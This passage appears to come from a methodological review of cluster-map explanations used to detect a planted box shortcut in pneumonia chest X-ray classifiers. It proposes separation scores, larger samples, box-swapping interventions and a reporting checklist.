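Suppose an X-ray has 60 lung locations, 120 other body locations and 16 locations affected by the box. The lung and body centroids are a distance h apart, and the box's centroid is a distance D from each. With K = 2, giving the box its own cluster forces the lungs and body to share the other, which adds 60 × 120/180 × h², or 40h², to J. Merging the box with the lungs instead adds 16 × 60/76 × D², or 12.6D², and merging it with the body adds slightly more. The lungs are therefore merged with the body once D is more than about 1.8h. Training with the box could increase D past this threshold without changing h. The lungs would then disappear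 from the cluster map, even though the features separated them from the body as well as before.

With K = 10 there are more clusters, but they also have to cover variation across 200 images. The first version doesn't give the number of those images that contained the box. If none did, nothing in the data would have led k-means to place a centroid for it, and the locations around the box were assigned to the nearest existing centroid. Refitting with K = 20, and with only unboxed images, would show whether the lungs reappear.

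A measure of lung separation that doesn't depend on K would be more useful still. With lung outlines drawn by a radiologist, let n_L and n_O be the numbers of locations inside and outside the lungs, and c_L and c_O their mean features. The share of the variance that lies between the two groups is

S = [n_L n_O/(n_L + n_O)] ‖c_L − c_O‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean of all the features xᵢ. S is 0 if lungs and surroundings have the same mean, and 1 if the features differ only by whether a location is in a lung.

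Computing S on X-rays without the box would separate two effects that look the same in the maps. If S is much lower for the network trained with the box than for the one trained without it, training with the shortcut weakened the separation of the lungs. If the two networks have similar S on these X-rays but S falls when the box is added, the box's features are dominating the variation. A linear probe for lung locations should accompany S, in case information about the lungs remains in directions with little variance.

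The second reading requires a comparison with an untrained network. Lungs are usually darker than the tissue around them, so a network could separate them without having learned anatomy. The current version of the paper also shows a ResNet50 map in which both lungs share a cluster, although they are mirror images of each other and lie apart. "Largely intact" lungs would be evidence of learning only if they stood out more clearly than in an untrained network's map.

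Earlier layers could also help. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared two ResNet18s trained on chest X-rays, one with planted shortcuts that always accompanied the disease. Probes measured the network's confidence at each layer. Diffuse noise used as a shortcut produced excessive confidence from the earliest layers, while small, localised shortcuts did so mainly in later ones.

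The black box is localised, so it was sensible to look for it in the last two blocks. The same result suggests that the lungs might still stand out in block 2 even if they are missing from the later blocks. Mapping each block separately would test this.

### More images and more networks

The first version concludes that an encoder trained without the box may not detect it unless it covers something important. But the box was near the liver in one X-ray and over the lung in another, so the difference in results could come from the X-rays themselves. Placing the box at both positions in both X-rays would remove this problem.

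An unchanged map is also weak evidence that the box had no effect on the encoder's features, since features can change while staying in the same cluster. It would be better to subtract the features of the unboxed X-ray from those of the boxed one and plot the length of the difference at each location. This map needs no clustering and would show how far the box's influence spreads in each of the four networks.

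Two X-rays are too few for a general claim. *ExSum* (2022), a study of how people generalise from explanations, points out that someone who says a model relies on a watermark usually means that it does so in any image containing one. Even if the box changes the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays, the true share of X-rays in which it does so could be as low as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a share of 22% would still give that result about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Raising that lower limit to 95% would take 59 randomly chosen X-rays, all with the same result.

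The number of networks matters as much as the number of images. Boubekki and colleagues don't report training any of the four networks more than once, so a difference between two of them could come from their random starting weights. With one network per condition, a test that shuffles the condition labels can't give a p-value below 1/2. With three per condition, the six networks can be assigned to the two conditions in 20 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20. Each network would also need several runs of k-means, since unstable clusters could produce similar differences.

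With enough networks, a score could replace the judgement by eye. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanation methods by how well their output reveals whether a model learned a planted artifact. A method gets the worst possible score if its explanations follow the same distribution for models that learned the artifact and models that didn't. For the X-rays, the test would be how well a rule can guess from a map alone whether a network was trained with the box, measured on networks that weren't used to fit the rule.

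In a toy example with a stripe as the artifact, even an ideal heatmap failed on images without the stripe from the class it did not accompany. The equivalent here is an unboxed X-ray with pneumonia. The test therefore has to include boxed images, and the results for boxed and unboxed images should be reported separately.

### Moving and erasing the box

To find out whether the network's answers depend on the box, researchers have to change the box and record the answers. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such changes to the data a direct way to explore a model's behaviour.

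When a shortcut is real, a realistic image without the suspect feature can be hard to produce. *RoentMod* (2025), which modifies chest X-rays with a generative model, notes that one earlier editing method introduced hallucinated content. The planted box avoids this problem because the original X-ray is identical except for the box.

The basic test needs four sets of X-rays, negative and pneumonia images, each with and without the box. Adding the box won't change the predictions of a network that ignores it, but a network that relies on it entirely will classify every X-ray with the box as negative and every one without it as pneumonia. Boubekki and colleagues report no prediction scores for their four networks, so we don't know how much any of them relied on the box. Moving the box around each X-ray would show whether its effect depends on what it covers, and testing a grey box of the same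 size would help separate the effect of its colour from that of its shape.

*DeCoDEx* (2024) used a similar artifact, a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of chest X-rays. The dot appeared in most images of patients with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and in a minority of those of healthy patients. An image generator edited the X-rays to change the classifier's prediction. Without extra guidance, it mostly altered the dot instead of the signs of disease. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the dot than a cluster around the dot would be, because the edits were chosen for their effect on the prediction.

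The paired X-rays also make it possible to connect the answer to the cluster. Let hᵣ be the last-block features at location r with the box, and h′ᵣ the features at the same location without it. For a network that averages its last features before a linear classifier, as a ResNet50 normally does, the box changes the pneumonia score by

Δs = (1/R) Σᵣ (hᵣ − h′ᵣ) · w,

where R is the number of locations and w is the classifier's weight vector. Suppose the box lowers the score by 4, and the 40 locations in its cluster account for 3 of that. The cluster then carries 75% of the effect while covering about 20% of the grid.

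Replacing the cluster's features with those from the unboxed X-ray would remove exactly this part of the effect. This is less disruptive than replacing them with an average, because the new features come from the same patient and the same positions. For earlier blocks, researchers would make the same replacement and run the rest of the network, with matched control regions as in the dog example. If the regions outside the cluster account for much of the effect, the cluster's border is a poor guide to where the network stores information about the box.

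### What to report with a cluster map

Checking a cluster map requires enough detail to reproduce it and to see which alternatives its makers tried. The table lists what to report and how each item relates to the X-ray maps.

| What to report | Why it matters for the X-ray maps |
|---|---|
| Encoder, training data and number of trainings | One network per condition can't separate the effect of the box from chance. |
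| Input size and grid | They limit how closely a cluster can fit the box. |
| Layer and feature type, before or after normalisation | A localised shortcut may appear only in later blocks. |
| Distance, and any scaling of features or blocks | The scaling formula changed between versions. |
| Algorithm, K and results for other values of K | Lungs that merge with their surroundings at K = 10 may separate at K = 20. |
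| Images used to fit the centroids | The number of boxed images affects whether the box gets a centroid. |
| Random seeds and agreement between runs | The borders around the lungs may depend on the start. |
| Test images and how the researchers chose them | Two selected X-rays can't show how common an effect is. |
| Scores and the rule for matching clusters to labels | A number for lung separation could replace "largely intact". |
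| Baselines, including an untrained network and groups based on brightness | Dark lungs may stand out without any training. |
| Interventions and their controls | Only these can show that the answer depends on the box. |

Publishing the features or the trained weights would help even more, because others could then try a different K or distance themselves.

### What the map added to a prediction score

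A network that checks only for the box would score 100% on test images with the box in every negative X-ray, so accuracy alone would not reveal the shortcut. Erasing the box would reveal it, but researchers would have to suspect the box first. A cluster map might raise that suspicion by giving the same colour to an anatomically meaningless patch in many negative X-rays. Boubekki and colleagues knew about the box in advance, so their experiment doesn't show how often someone would notice an unknown shortcut this way.

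The method is also less promising for shortcuts without a clear location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images even when experts can't see the relevant signals. Signals like these, or the diffuse noise in the ResNet18 experiment, could affect the whole image without producing a distinct patch on a map.

The map can also show whether a network still separates the lungs in its features, which a prediction score can't. Two networks could both call every boxed X-ray negative even though only one still separates the lungs, and they might need different repairs. If the features still contain what is needed to recognise pneumonia, retraining only the classifier on unboxed X-rays may be enough. A network that has lost this information needs its encoder retrained. Separate lungs on the map would be encouraging,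 but we would still need to test whether the retrained classifier can detect pneumonia in new, unboxed X-rays.
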